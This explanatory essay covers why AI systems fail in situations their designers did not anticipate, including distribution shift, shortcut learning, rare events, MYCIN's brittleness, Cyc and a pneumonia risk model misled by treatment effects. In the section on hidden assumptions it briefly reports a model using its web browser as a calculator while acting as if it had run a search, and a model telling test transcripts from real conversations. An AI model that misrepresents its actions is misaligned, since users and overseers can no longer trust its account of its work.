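# Why AI systems fail in situations their designers did not foresee

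## Training, testing and the situations both leave out

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems often work well in situations their designers tested and fail in ones the designers did not think of. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, would recommend two weeks of an antibiotic and nothing else for a patient with cholera, who would die long before the course ended. In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis drove past school buses that had stopped to let children on or off. Both systems had done well in tests. Those results gave little protection because of what such tests measure, which depends on how people build the systems.

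### Rules, examples and the held-out test

The older way to build an AI system is to write rules. Programmers interview experts and turn their answers into rules such as "if the laboratory finds this organism and the patient has that symptom, draw this conclusion." The result is called an expert system. Some cases may fall under no rule. Others may fall under a rule whose writer never considered that kind of case, which is worse because the program then returns an answer as it would for any other case.

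Machine learning replaces hand-written rules with examples. It suits tasks for which examples are easy to gather but, in the words of the textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024), "manually coding a certain function is unfeasible." Photographs of cows are easy to collect, for instance, even though nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels make a cow. Each example has a label, which is the answer the system learns to predict. During training, a program adjusts the system's internal numbers (often many millions of them) a little at a time so that the outputs match the labels more often. The result is a kind of rule that no person wrote and that usually no person can read.

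*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) compares trained systems with ordinary software for automatic braking. In the ordinary software, an engineer decides in advance how the car responds to its radar, and colleagues can review that decision. Nobody has made that decision for a trained system, which produces its response to a particular scene only when the car encounters it, after testing has ended.

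A large enough system can memorise its training labels, so agreement with them proves little. Developers therefore measure performance on a held-out test set, made up of examples that play no part in training but usually come from the same source as the training data. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) describes a typical procedure. Developers divide the data at random, commonly with two-thirds for training and one-third for testing, train the system on the larger part, and score it on the smaller part. They score it only once, because developers who keep consulting the test set end up choosing whatever happens to score well on it. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split the "one simple trick" on which machine learning depends.

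The score may be accuracy, the share of right answers. For systems that output a degree of risk instead of a yes or no, a common score is the AUC, which is the chance that the system rates a random positive case (such as a patient who has the disease) above a random negative one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

### What the test score estimates

The standard assumption is that training examples, test examples and all future cases are drawn independently from the same probability distribution. Each case is an input paired with its correct label, and the distribution is roughly a list of every possible case with how often each turns up. Duke University's lecture slides *Validation and Testing* state explicitly that the assumption covers the data a system receives in use.

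If the assumption holds, the share of wrong answers on the test set is an unbiased estimate of the true error rate e, the share of wrong answers on P. The standard error of this estimate is √(e(1 − e)/n), where n is the number of test cases. If a system errs on 5% of 10,000 test cases, its true error rate is very probably within half a percentage point of 5%. A large part of the method's appeal is that it requires no knowledge of the system's inner workings.

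But the test score estimates the error rate only on P. If the cases in use come from a different distribution, Q, the error rate that matters is the one on Q, and the test score puts no limit on it without some further assumption about how Q relates to P. This difference between the mix of cases in training and the mix in use is called distribution shift.

A random split makes the training and test sets similar, because the developer has shuffled them together, but it doesn't make future cases similar to them. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) give the example of MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits. The original digits came from different groups of writers under different conditions, and the makers of MNIST shuffled them so that the training and test sets had similar mixes of writers. They point out that shuffling is "something that we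 do, not something that Nature does for us". It also discards the information a careful tester would most want, which is how much the data change from one group of writers to the next.

More mathematics does not solve this problem. *Available Guardrails* (2026) studies systems that answer only when they can meet a guaranteed level of precision (the share of their answers that are right), and every guarantee in it applies only to the distribution used for certification. One experiment uses requests to a virtual assistant, including some the assistant cannot handle. When such requests rose to 30% of the traffic, the precision of a system certified on the old mix fell to 0.753. Correcting exactly for the new mix brought precision back to 0.935, but the system then answered fewer than half of the requests. A shift is harder to repair when it changes which answers are right but leaves the inputs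 looking the same, because the system then needs new labels.

The people running a system usually lack fresh labels. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) describes this problem in radar, where the correct answer for each echo is generally unobservable during operation, so operators cannot measure the error rate directly. A detector can get worse for some time before anyone finds out.

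### Cows, camels and the background

Arjovsky and colleagues also give the standard thought experiment, in which most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show desert. A network trained on these photographs may learn to label green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels, and then fail on a cow on a beach.

Suppose a collection of photos is split evenly between cows and camels, and the background (grass for cows, sand for camels) matches the animal in 95% of them. A rule based only on the background would score 95% on a held-out test set from this collection. A rule based on the animal's shape would make some mistakes, because animals stand at odd angles or behind fences, but it would score 93% wherever the photos were taken. A developer who selects by test score would pick the background rule.

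| Where the photographs come from | Background matches animal | Background rule | Shape rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original collection | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| A country with sandier farms | 80% | 80% | 93% |
| Random backgrounds | 50% | 50% | 93% |
| Backgrounds deliberately swapped | 0% | 0% | 93% |

The background rule's accuracy equals the matching rate, so it falls to chance where backgrounds are random. A larger test set from the same source only makes the developer more likely to choose the wrong rule. The background rule scores higher about 97% of the time with 1,000 test photographs, and practically always with 10,000. Giving the system both cues does not help either. The background is more reliable in this collection (odds of 19 to 1 that it is right, against about 13 to 1 for shape), so the most accurate way to combine the cues is to follow the background whenever they disagree,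 which means ignoring shape altogether. The training worked as it should, but the developer mistakenly treated the 95% matching rate as a property of cows, when it reflected which pictures photographers had taken.

*PairCLIP-SWA* (2026) describes a similar failure in a detector of faked images. Its developers compared several versions of the detector on a validation set, a second held-out set used to choose between versions. The selected versions scored about 98.4% on that set but only 88.85% on the final test images. They made 1,216 errors on the test images, of which 1,143 were genuine photographs rejected as fakes. A version that had ranked last on the validation set made only 571 errors. Although both sets came from one collection, a drop of nearly ten points over roughly 11,000 images is far too large for chance, so the two sets must have differed systematically.

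Two kinds of test could expose the background rule. External validation tests a system on data from a place or period that played no part in building it. This works only if the new data happens to break the assumption; photographs from a second country with equally green pastures would give 95% again. A stress test varies one condition that the ordinary test set holds fixed, as in the table's last row. Varying the background would settle whether the system relies on it, but someone has to suspect the background before they can design that test.

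Arjovsky and colleagues wanted a method that needs no such suspicion. They keep data from different sources apart and look for features that support the same best classifier in every source. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of one country's photographs and 90% of another's, with camels on sand equally often. Grass then signals "cow" at odds of 4 to 1 in the first country and 9 to 1 in the second, so no single weight on grass is right for both. The method should drop grass and keep shape, which carries the same weight in both countries. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states that this approach assumes the misleading cue varies across the training sources. If the background matches 95% of the time in all of them, grass looks exactly as dependable as shape. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (2021) turned the cows and camels into a formal test problem, with matching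 rates of 95%, 97% and 99% and an animal signal a hundred times fainter than the background's. It warns that methods of this type may still accept solutions that use the misleading cue.

Researchers call a cue like the grass a shortcut, and the chest X-ray models described later relied on several. A related problem, underspecification, occurs when many models score the same on a test but behave differently in use.

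### Rare situations

A test can also miss a failure when the test conditions match those the system will face in use. Suppose a situation arises once in 100,000 taxi trips, and a company tests its driverless cars on 10,000 trips sampled at random from the traffic they will later serve. The chance that the situation never comes up in testing is (1 − 1/100,000)^10,000, or about 90%. A fleet making 500,000 trips a week would then encounter it about five times a week. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once in testing, the company would need about 300,000 test trips.

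There may be very many such situations, each rare but together common, which engineers call the long tail. Suppose there are 1,000 kinds, each arising once in 100,000 trips. Together they would occur on about one trip in a hundred. The 10,000 test trips would include about 95 of the 1,000 kinds and miss the rest, while the fleet would encounter about 5,000 such events every week. Fixing them one at a time is slow, because each fix removes only a thousandth of the problem. Cummings (2021), in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings*, raises this doubt about collecting more examples for every gap that appears, and calls the practice "finger-in-the-dyke engineering".

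The same arithmetic applies to language models, with larger numbers. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, note that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. Tests can therefore miss failures even if the test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. At OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to narrow the gap by taking real conversations with an earlier model and having the new model write the next reply. They concede that a simulation of 1 million conversations is unlikely to show a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million. The chance of missing it is about 90%, as with the taxis, because the ratio is the same.

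### Where an assumption can enter

The problem in the cow example came from a hidden assumption, a condition that must hold for a system or its test result to be reliable but that its makers did not state or check. Hidden assumptions can also enter at points other than the choice of photographs.

- The rules of an expert system. Experts write down what seems worth writing down and leave out what everyone in their profession takes for granted.
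- The choice of examples. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, lists biased sampling among the causes of distribution shift, along with categories of thing that were absent from the training data altogether.
- The labels. A label may record something close to what the designers wanted (that a doctor ordered a treatment, for example) in place of the thing itself (that the patient needed it).
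- The test set. If it comes from the same source as the training data, it repeats whatever that source took for granted. Handmade tests can have the opposite fault of resembling nothing in ordinary use. Williams and colleagues had the model GPT-5.2 sort transcripts into tests and real conversations. It classed at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of conventional tests as tests, against 5.38% of real conversations.
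- The measure of success. An average over all photographs conceals that the background rule is wrong about every single cow on sand. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a system that doubled every patient's estimated risk would keep its AUC unchanged. *Evaluation Gaps in Machine Learning Practice* (2022), which examined papers from leading conferences on computer vision and language, found that researchers concentrate on a handful of evaluation methods and neglect many other properties of their models.
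- The conditions of use. For a driverless vehicle, regulators and engineers write some of these down as its operating domain: the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it has approval to run. Most systems have no such document, and conditions also change after release. Even the software around a model counts. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator, while acting as if it had run a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations. The real figure was 35.2, and they put the error down mainly to differences between their simulation and the live product.

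A system's failure outside its tested range does not show that its designers failed to foresee the situation. A situation is unanticipated only if the designers did not consider it. They may also have known of it and left it untested, because tests cost money or because it seemed too rare, or they may have known of it, perhaps even tested it, and still handled it badly. With the cow on the beach, the developer may never have thought about backgrounds, may have thought of beaches but had no beach photographs, or may have seen the 50% score and released the system with a fix that did not work. These cases look identical from outside but need very different remedies. For example, trying to imagine more situations does not help a company that had already listed the hazard. Telling the cases apart takes evidence from before the failure, such as design documents, test plans and warnings from staff,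 because almost any hazard looks obvious afterwards.

### Brittleness in old systems and new ones

An AI system is called brittle if it works well within the range its makers built it for but fails sharply just outside it, usually without warning. Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, argues that the field has never got rid of this problem. She writes that expert systems were brittle because the experts who wrote their rules relied on common-sense knowledge they were not aware of using, and so left it out. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on data, did away with handwritten rules, but Mitchell writes that "like all AI systems of the past", deep-learning systems make unpredictable errors when a situation differs from their training data. She attributes these errors to shortcuts. Brachman and Levesque (2022), in *Toward a New Science of Common Sense*, find that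 data-trained systems share the well-known brittleness of 1980s expert systems, and blame a lack of common sense for both.

The parallel fits the symptom well but the cause less closely. An expert system lacks knowledge that nobody wrote down, whereas the background rule is "knowledge" that nobody intended to put in. Mitchell, writing in mid-2021, before ChatGPT, also left open whether larger networks and more data would solve the problem. Failures from 2025 and 2026 are therefore a better test of her argument than those she knew about at the time.

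Lohn disputes that accuracy falls sharply when inputs differ from the training data. He took 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection, damaged them in ten ways (such as blur, noise, darkening and covered patches) at ten strengths, and ran five image-recognition networks on the results. Accuracy mostly fell progressively as the damage increased, quickly for some kinds of damage and slowly for others, whereas a brittle system's accuracy should have dropped suddenly. Published figures for a speech recogniser, Deep Speech 2, showed a similar pattern. It got about 5% of words wrong on clear read speech and about 23% on Indian-accented English, where human listeners got 22% wrong. This is good evidence against the idea that any departure from the training data makes a system fail, but it covers only departures that come in degrees, such as blur. Accuracy may not decline gradually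 in situations that differ in kind, such as a driverless taxi meeting a stopped school bus.

Lohn also disputes the claim that these systems work well inside their range. Even under ideal conditions, the best image classifiers of 2020 got more than one picture in a hundred wrong, an error rate orders of magnitude higher than the standards for safety-critical equipment allow. Some failures that people attribute to strange situations may be ordinary errors that happened to occur in memorable circumstances.

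Judging how much of the trouble comes from hidden assumptions, and how much from ordinary error or known hazards, requires looking at particular cases. The nine that follow were chosen because they left unusually good records, such as accident investigations, published experiments and companies' own accounts of what went wrong. They can show how such failures happen but not how often, because successful handling of new situations and small failures that nobody investigates leave few records.

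## MYCIN, a medical expert system that did not know its limits

Researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN in the 1970s to advise doctors on bacterial infections of the blood, and later extended it to meningitis, an infection of the membranes around the brain and spinal cord. The task is hard because doctors often have to choose antibiotics before the laboratory has identified the organism. In a blinded test on such cases, outside specialists accepted MYCIN's prescriptions slightly more often than those of Stanford faculty. But the program could not detect when a patient fell outside the range of cases it was built for. Its developers and critics documented the reasons in detail, and one group of researchers spent decades working on a remedy.

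### How MYCIN chose an antibiotic

MYCIN's developers worked with infectious disease specialists to write its medical knowledge as if-then rules. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) gives an example involving corticosteroids, drugs that weaken the body's defences. Under this rule, if a patient receiving corticosteroids has bacterial meningitis and no laboratory result has identified the organism, the cause may be *E. coli* (0.4), *Klebsiella* (0.2) or *Pseudomonas*. The numbers, called certainty factors, combine how likely an organism is with how important it is to consider when choosing a drug, so they are not probabilities. *The Problem of Evaluation*, a chapter by MYCIN's developers, reports that the program's decisions hardly changed when two team members tried a wide range of other values for these numbers.

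The program worked backwards from a goal, a method known as backward chaining. Its top goal was to find the best treatment, which required determining which organisms to treat, so it looked up every rule that could name an organism. Before applying the steroid rule, MYCIN had to determine whether the rule's four conditions were met, so each condition became a goal with its own rules. If no rule could settle a point, MYCIN prompted the doctor for the information.

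MYCIN printed full sentences but accepted only single words or standard phrases from the doctor. The Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy explained in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense* (1984) that this avoided the difficulty of interpreting freely written English. A doctor could type "why" to see the rule behind a question, but could not volunteer a fact that MYCIN had no question for.

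MYCIN could also infer a lot from a single answer. In one consultation that Clancey prints, it asks whether the patient is a "compromised host", meaning someone with weakened defences, and the doctor answers "no". MYCIN then uses one rule to conclude with complete certainty that the patient is not immunosuppressed, and another to conclude from this, also with complete certainty, that the patient has not received corticosteroids. It therefore never asks about them. The rules worked only if the doctor had already thought of steroids when answering the broader question, and a doctor who had forgotten a steroid prescription would have got no reminder.

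### The blinded evaluation of 1979

In MYCIN's first two formal tests, both on blood infections, specialists approved about 75% of its advice. They knew they were rating a computer, and the developers suspected them of holding it to a stricter standard. One judge objected that the computer lacked "an adequate sense of how sick this patient is". In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) removed this source of bias by hiding which prescriptions came from the program.

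A physician unfamiliar with MYCIN's methods chose ten difficult meningitis cases from the records of a county hospital, with at least one each of the tuberculous, fungal, viral and bacterial forms. Five Stanford faculty members, a fellow in infectious diseases, a resident and a medical student prescribed treatment from detailed summaries of each patient's history, examination, laboratory data and events up to treatment. They had no time limit and could use any reference books. MYCIN worked from the same summaries, and the hospital's original treatment was the tenth prescription for each case. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a computer had produced any of them.

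| Prescriber | Judged acceptable (of 80 judgements) | Accepted by a majority of judges (of 10 cases) | Cases in which the drugs missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Best-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Mean of the five faculty members | 44.4 (55.5%) | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Infectious disease fellow | 48 (60%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
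| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN finished ahead of the best faculty member by only two judgements out of 80, so the result supports the claim that it prescribed as well as the faculty, but not that it prescribed better. Neither MYCIN nor the hospital's own doctors missed a treatable organism, but MYCIN used fewer drugs. The doctors gave several broad-spectrum drugs at once, and in six of the eight cases in which they gave two or three drugs, one or none would have been enough. The three MYCIN prescriptions that failed to win a majority were all for penicillin alone, where many judges wanted two drugs.

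The judges were an imperfect standard, since any two of them disagreed, on average, 4 times in 10 about whether a prescription was acceptable. The developers counted MYCIN as correct if it agreed with the experts, even if both turned out to be wrong. In a later analysis, they scored the judges' own prescriptions against one another. The judges averaged 69.9%, and half of them scored higher than the best of the ten original prescribers. On meningitis cases, then, MYCIN performed like a good specialist, but perhaps not as well as the leading ones.

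None of this tested whether MYCIN could recognize a case outside its field. All ten patients had meningitis, and a physician had already examined each one, decided which findings mattered and put them into medical language. Yu and colleagues deliberately picked hard and varied cases, because a run of ordinary admissions might have covered a narrower range of meningitis. The several hundred further test cases they mention were also meningitis cases. A doctor on a ward could enter any patient, so there was no support for the usual assumption that future cases resemble the test cases.

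Yu and colleagues, who developed MYCIN, called for further studies in a clinical environment. *The Problem of Evaluation* lists nine steps from first design to general release, and comparing a program's advice with that of experts is only the fourth. The fifth is a trial with the intended users in their own setting, which essentially no expert system had formally undergone.

### Cholera and unknown bacteria

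McCarthy had argued since 1958 that programs need common sense. In his 1984 lecture, he called expert systems "brittle" because they are difficult to extend beyond the scope their designers originally intended and because "they usually don't recognize their own limitations".

McCarthy's main example is a cholera patient for whom MYCIN recommends two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but cholera would kill the patient first by draining the body of fluid. *Common Sense Knowledge*, a later part of the same lecture, traces the error to the form of the rules, which go straight from answers about the patient to a treatment without predicting what will happen to the patient. The doctors who supplied the rules had thought about the effects of treatment, but only their conclusions went into the program. MYCIN could hold information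 about bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but it had no concept of illness or death.

Adding those concepts would have been difficult. A drug kills bacteria while the patient loses fluid, and McCarthy thought that representing such simultaneous events was a major unsolved problem in AI.

MYCIN rejected the names of bacteria that were missing from its vocabulary. Doctors came to understand Legionnaires' disease only after the program was finished, so anyone who entered the organism that causes it would have got the reply "unrecognized response". That reply is unhelpful but fairly safe, because the doctor can see that the program has failed. MYCIN gave no such warning for cholera, because it had entries for both the organism and a drug that kills it.

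MYCIN's designers deliberately limited it to particular infections, and cholera, an infection of the intestine, was not one of them. They did not make the program check whether a case fell within those limits, and relied on the doctor to do so.

### The doctor as a safeguard

In the lecture, McCarthy accepted that this reliance might be reasonable, since MYCIN does fairly well without common sense if its user has some and understands the program's limits. A physician who read the cholera advice would presumably know that the fluid loss needed treating and look elsewhere for how to do it. In the discussion printed with *Common Sense Reasoning*, the lecture's closing part, a questioner suggested that a patient is safe only if at least two of the program, the physician and the patient have common sense. McCarthy replied that the physician was supposed to supply it, and that it was unclear whether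 MYCIN needed it too.

The cholera patient is also hypothetical, because MYCIN never entered routine clinical use. McCarthy asked experts whether it would be appropriate to sell the program to doctors for their own computers. Some said yes, provided someone kept it up to date with new drugs, tests and bacteria. Others thought it was far from usable outside experiments because it could not detect cases beyond its limitations.

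The defence works well for cholera, since a doctor can be expected to know that severe fluid loss is dangerous. It is weaker for subtler mistakes. Yu and colleagues recommended MYCIN for physicians with limited experience of particular infections, and these physicians are the least likely to notice a bad recommendation. Their study measured MYCIN's advice on its own, so it does not show how often a doctor using the program would have caught an error.

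### A rule without its reason

William Clancey, who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, found another weakness when he tried to use the rules for teaching. His program GUIDON was meant to teach medical students the experts' knowledge. Students want to know why a rule is correct, and the rules did not contain that information.

A rule against prescribing tetracycline to children under eight had puzzled Clancey from the start. The drug binds to growing bone, which permanently blackens the teeth, and people do not want black teeth. The rule includes only the child's age and the ban. A doctor who knows the reason for the ban can work out when to break it. If an infection may kill the child and tetracycline would stop it, saving the child matters more than avoiding discoloured teeth. MYCIN could not weigh the two because the rule contained nothing about teeth and the program had no representation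 of death.

Clancey points out that the experts did not need to go through the intermediate steps each time, because those steps generally stay the same from one problem to the next. Many physicians could not explain why a rule they followed was correct, or explained it only slowly and tentatively. Such a rule works as long as the skipped steps hold. It fails in the unusual case where one of them changes, and nobody can tell from the rule what that step was.

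Some of the skipped steps had little to do with medicine. One rule links alcoholism to particular causes of meningitis, but only for patients older than 17, because the rule's author assumed that children are not alcoholics. If a 16-year-old drank heavily, MYCIN would reject the rule on age before checking the condition about alcohol. The program did not mark the age limit as a social assumption rather than a medical fact.

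Clancey also describes an outbreak of meningitis caused by the fungus *Coccidioides* in the San Francisco Bay Area. Patients normally had to visit the San Joaquin Valley to be exposed to the fungus, but this time freak winds had carried it to them. The case "violates all the rules", yet a specialist could make sense of it by thinking about how the disease spreads. Clancey tells the story with the explanation already known, so it does not show how quickly specialists worked it out.

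For a successor program, NEOMYCIN, Clancey needed many hours with the people who wrote the original rules to recover the reasons behind them. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) writes that, with hindsight, he would have given MYCIN to medical students and challenged them to find patients in the clinic on whom it failed, and to explain why. The 1979 evaluation included no stress test of this kind, which would have needed little more than the program and some willing students.

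### Exceptions without end

Recording the reason for every rule would still not have been enough, because reasons have exceptions too. Nobody can list in advance all the conditions that must hold for a rule to be correct, which McCarthy called the qualification problem. The standard example, which McCarthy uses in *Common Sense Reasoning*, is the rule that birds can fly. It fails for penguins, ostriches and birds that have lost certain feathers. More exceptions may turn up later, and some of those will have exceptions of their own.

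Ordinary mathematical logic is poorly suited to this, because a conclusion that follows from some facts still follows when more facts are added. In everyday reasoning, new facts can change a conclusion. If you learn that a friend has a car, you may decide to ask for a lift. You drop the idea when you hear that the car is being repaired, and take it up again when you hear that it will be ready in half an hour.

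McCarthy developed a formal method for such reasoning, called circumscription. One common way to apply it is to write the rule as "if x is a bird and x is not abnormal, then x can fly", and have the program assume that as few things are abnormal as the known facts allow. If the only known fact is that Tweety is a bird, the smallest possible set of abnormal things is empty, so the program concludes that Tweety can fly. If someone adds that Tweety is a penguin and that penguins are abnormal, the smallest set becomes {Tweety}, and the program withdraws its conclusion without anyone having to rewrite the rule.

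This lets a program act without a complete list of exceptions, but the program still needs the fact about penguins. A version of MYCIN with the rule "tetracycline is sufficient treatment unless something is abnormal" would have given the same advice for cholera if it lacked the fact that cholera drains the body of fluid. Someone still had to supply a very large number of ordinary facts.

### Cyc and the attempt to write down common sense

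In 1984, at a research company in Austin, Texas, Douglas Lenat and Mary Shepherd began trying to build Cyc, a single store of general knowledge that any expert system could use. In *CYC*, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985) quote McCarthy on brittleness and argue that people cope with surprises by falling back on more general knowledge. A doctor whose specialist knowledge runs out can still use what everybody knows about bodies, objects and other people. If that fails, the doctor can borrow from a distant subject, for example by treating an infection as an invading army and trying to contain it. An expert system has no other knowledge to fall back on when its specialist knowledge runs out.

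The main example is a rule that any medical program might contain: if a doctor asks whether the patient has some symptom and the patient says yes, conclude that the patient has it. This kind of rule fails when a patient lies, for example about drug use. A programmer could add exceptions one at a time as mistakes were found, but Cyc was supposed to derive them. Once someone had told it that an interview question is a kind of query, it could use general facts about communication and memory. Communication requires a listener who understands and a speaker who wants to convey the message, and an answer from memory requires an accurate memory. The exceptions are the cases where one of these requirements isn't met. The patient may have misunderstood the question, may not want to tell the truth or may have misremembered, and the doctor may have misunderstood the reply.

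Lenat and colleagues admitted that this list has no end, since one could always look a level deeper and find less likely exceptions. Cyc would have let a program produce likely exceptions when it needed them, which may be all that people do, but it could not have listed every exception and so would not have solved the qualification problem.

The Cyc team planned to start from a one-volume encyclopedia and write down what its articles left unsaid. For example, a short entry on coke, the fuel made from coal, leaves out that half a piece of coke is still coke, and that nobody would make it unless it was worth more than the coal, because readers are expected to know this already. The team would encode 400 articles of different types by hand, and a larger staff would then add the remaining 30,000 or so between 1988 and 1993 by copying and editing similar entries. At one paragraph per person per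 day, the work would take about 150 person-years. This estimate relied on a guess that the need for new common-sense entries would fall from dozens per article to about one for every ten articles. The team planned for Cyc to eventually gather more knowledge by reading on its own.

Lenat (1995) reported that the team had written about a million such statements by hand. They covered matters as basic as "Water makes things wet" and "Inanimate objects don't get diseases", two examples listed in *Common Sense Reasoning – From Cyc to Intelligent Assistant*. Lenat also wrote that the two founders had started out "knowing we had little chance of success" but saw no alternative. Commercial work followed, including a project with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies, which MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described in 2016.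 For that project, the developers had to add new information to Cyc before doctors could use it.

Recent assessments of Cyc are mostly unfavourable. Liu's essay *Cyc* (2025), subtitled an obituary, estimates that the project took 40 years, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years to produce 30 million rules, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) says Cyc had a lukewarm reception outside Cycorp, the company behind it, possibly because the system is closed. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025), Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues are more sympathetic and want to build an open resource with similar aims. But they also complain of restricted access, and they note that machine translation, speech understanding and other tasks Lenat had in mind for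 Cyc have advanced largely by other means.

This record is strong evidence against writing common sense down by hand. It is weaker evidence about whether McCarthy and Lenat were right that expert systems were brittle because they lacked general knowledge. The 1985 paper proposed testing this directly by connecting expert systems to Cyc and measuring how much they improved. Outside researchers were in a poor position to run that test because most of Cyc was closed to them.

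### General knowledge from language models

Language models have since learned a great deal of general knowledge from text, without anyone writing it down as rules. If asked how to treat cholera, a present-day model will answer that the patient needs fluids urgently. Chaudhri and colleagues agree that such models do very well on tasks that require knowledge about the world, but they are concerned that most of this knowledge is implicit and that researchers have struggled to give formal guarantees about how and when a model uses it. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, had proposed combining language models with a system like Cyc for this reason, so that people could check each step of an argument and where its facts came from.

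In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) treated each model as another survey respondent and found that most scored below the median human on common sense. The models they tested are now well over a year old. Small models did surprisingly well against much larger ones, which suggests that the test depends more on how closely a model's judgements match those of ordinary people than on how many facts it has absorbed.

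Language models now contain the fact MYCIN lacked, that cholera causes dehydration, but they may not bring up fluids when a doctor asks only which antibiotic to give. A programmer could read MYCIN's rules and see that none of them mentioned dehydration. A language model has no such list of rules, so in practice the way to find out whether it will bring up fluids is to try the case.

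## Two hospital risk scores whose data reflected doctors' decisions

MYCIN's knowledge came from what doctors told its programmers. By the 1990s, researchers could instead train a program on hospital records, which show what happened to thousands of patients. But what happens to a patient depends partly on what the doctors do, and a program that leaves this out can rate patients as low-risk when they did well because of their treatment. Researchers found an error of this kind in their pneumonia models before the models were used in patient care. But hundreds of US hospitals had already adopted a warning score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when outside researchers showed that its apparent accuracy came mainly from predictions made after doctors had begun to act.

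### Choosing pneumonia patients to treat at home

In 1987, pneumonia led to more than 900,000 hospital admissions in the United States and cost over 3 billion dollars. Some of those patients could have recovered at home more cheaply and comfortably if doctors had known whom they could safely send there. Researchers at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University tried to identify these patients by predicting who would die.

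In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) used the records of 14,199 adults from 78 hospitals. Each record listed 46 findings, such as age, asthma, breathing rate, blood tests and chest X-ray results, and whether the patient died in hospital. About 11% of the patients did. The researchers picked 9,847 patients at random for training and kept the other 4,352 for testing.

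The researchers compared eight methods, including logistic regression (a standard statistical technique that gives each finding a weight and adds up the weights), a neural network, and a program that learned if-then rules from the data. Because the aim was to find low-risk patients, the main measure was how many of the patients predicted to survive had died. Of the roughly 30% of patients each model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% died.

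In *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models*, Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) describe adjusting the rule learner to suit the project's doctors. They set a larger penalty for classing a patient who died as low risk than for the opposite mistake, and raised that penalty in steps. At a ratio of 30 to 1, the program classed 1,521 of the 4,352 test patients as low risk, and 15 of them died, which matched the 1% death rate that the doctors considered acceptable. But all 1,521 had received hospital treatment, so the result did not show that this third of the patients could safely have stayed at home.

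### How asthma came to look protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that, on one of the project's data sets, the program learned the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia much more dangerous for a patient outside hospital, so doctors usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care. The treatment there worked so well that these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

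The records were accurate, but they answered a different question from the one the researchers were asking. If x stands for a patient's findings and t for the treatment, then

P(death | x) = Σₜ P(t | x) × P(death | x, t)

The left side is the death rate in the records, which is what a model learns to predict. The right side shows that this rate is an average of the death rates under each treatment, weighted by how often doctors chose it. Suppose that doctors send 90% of asthmatic patients to intensive care, where 4% die, and 10% to an ordinary ward, where 14% die. (All these figures are invented.) The recorded death rate for asthmatics is then 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 14% = 5%, well below the 11% for patients in general. If 20% of asthmatics would die at home, neither these records nor more of the same kind would reveal it, because they include nobody who stayed at home.

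The models also had no information about treatment, since a tool for deciding where to treat someone can use only what doctors know beforehand. The models therefore could not separate the effect of asthma from the effect of the intensive care that patients with asthma received.

A model with this error can score better on a held-out test than a model without it. Suppose the test set includes 400 asthmatic patients, of whom 20 died after intensive treatment. A model that gives each of them a 5% risk predicts 20 deaths, which matches the actual number. A model that gives each of them a 20% risk, the correct figure for treatment at home, predicts 80 deaths and appears badly wrong. It would also have a lower AUC, because it would rank many survivors above patients who died. A developer who selects by test score would therefore choose the model whose low risk scores would lead doctors to send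 asthmatics home. External validation would not reveal the error either if doctors at the new hospitals also sent asthmatic patients to intensive care.

Some parts of this story are better documented than others. Caruana took part in the original project but published the account about twenty years later, and the asthma rule does not appear in either of the 1990s papers. The 2015 paper does not report how many asthmatic patients went to intensive care. But the pattern is not in doubt, because Caruana and his coauthors found it again when they trained new models on data from the same 14,199 patients.

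### An assumption the researchers stated but had not tested

The researchers knew their data had a gap. Ambrosino and colleagues and Cooper and colleagues both wrote that their approach assumed patients who rarely die in hospital would also rarely die at home. But stating this assumption in general terms did not help identify the patients for whom it was false.

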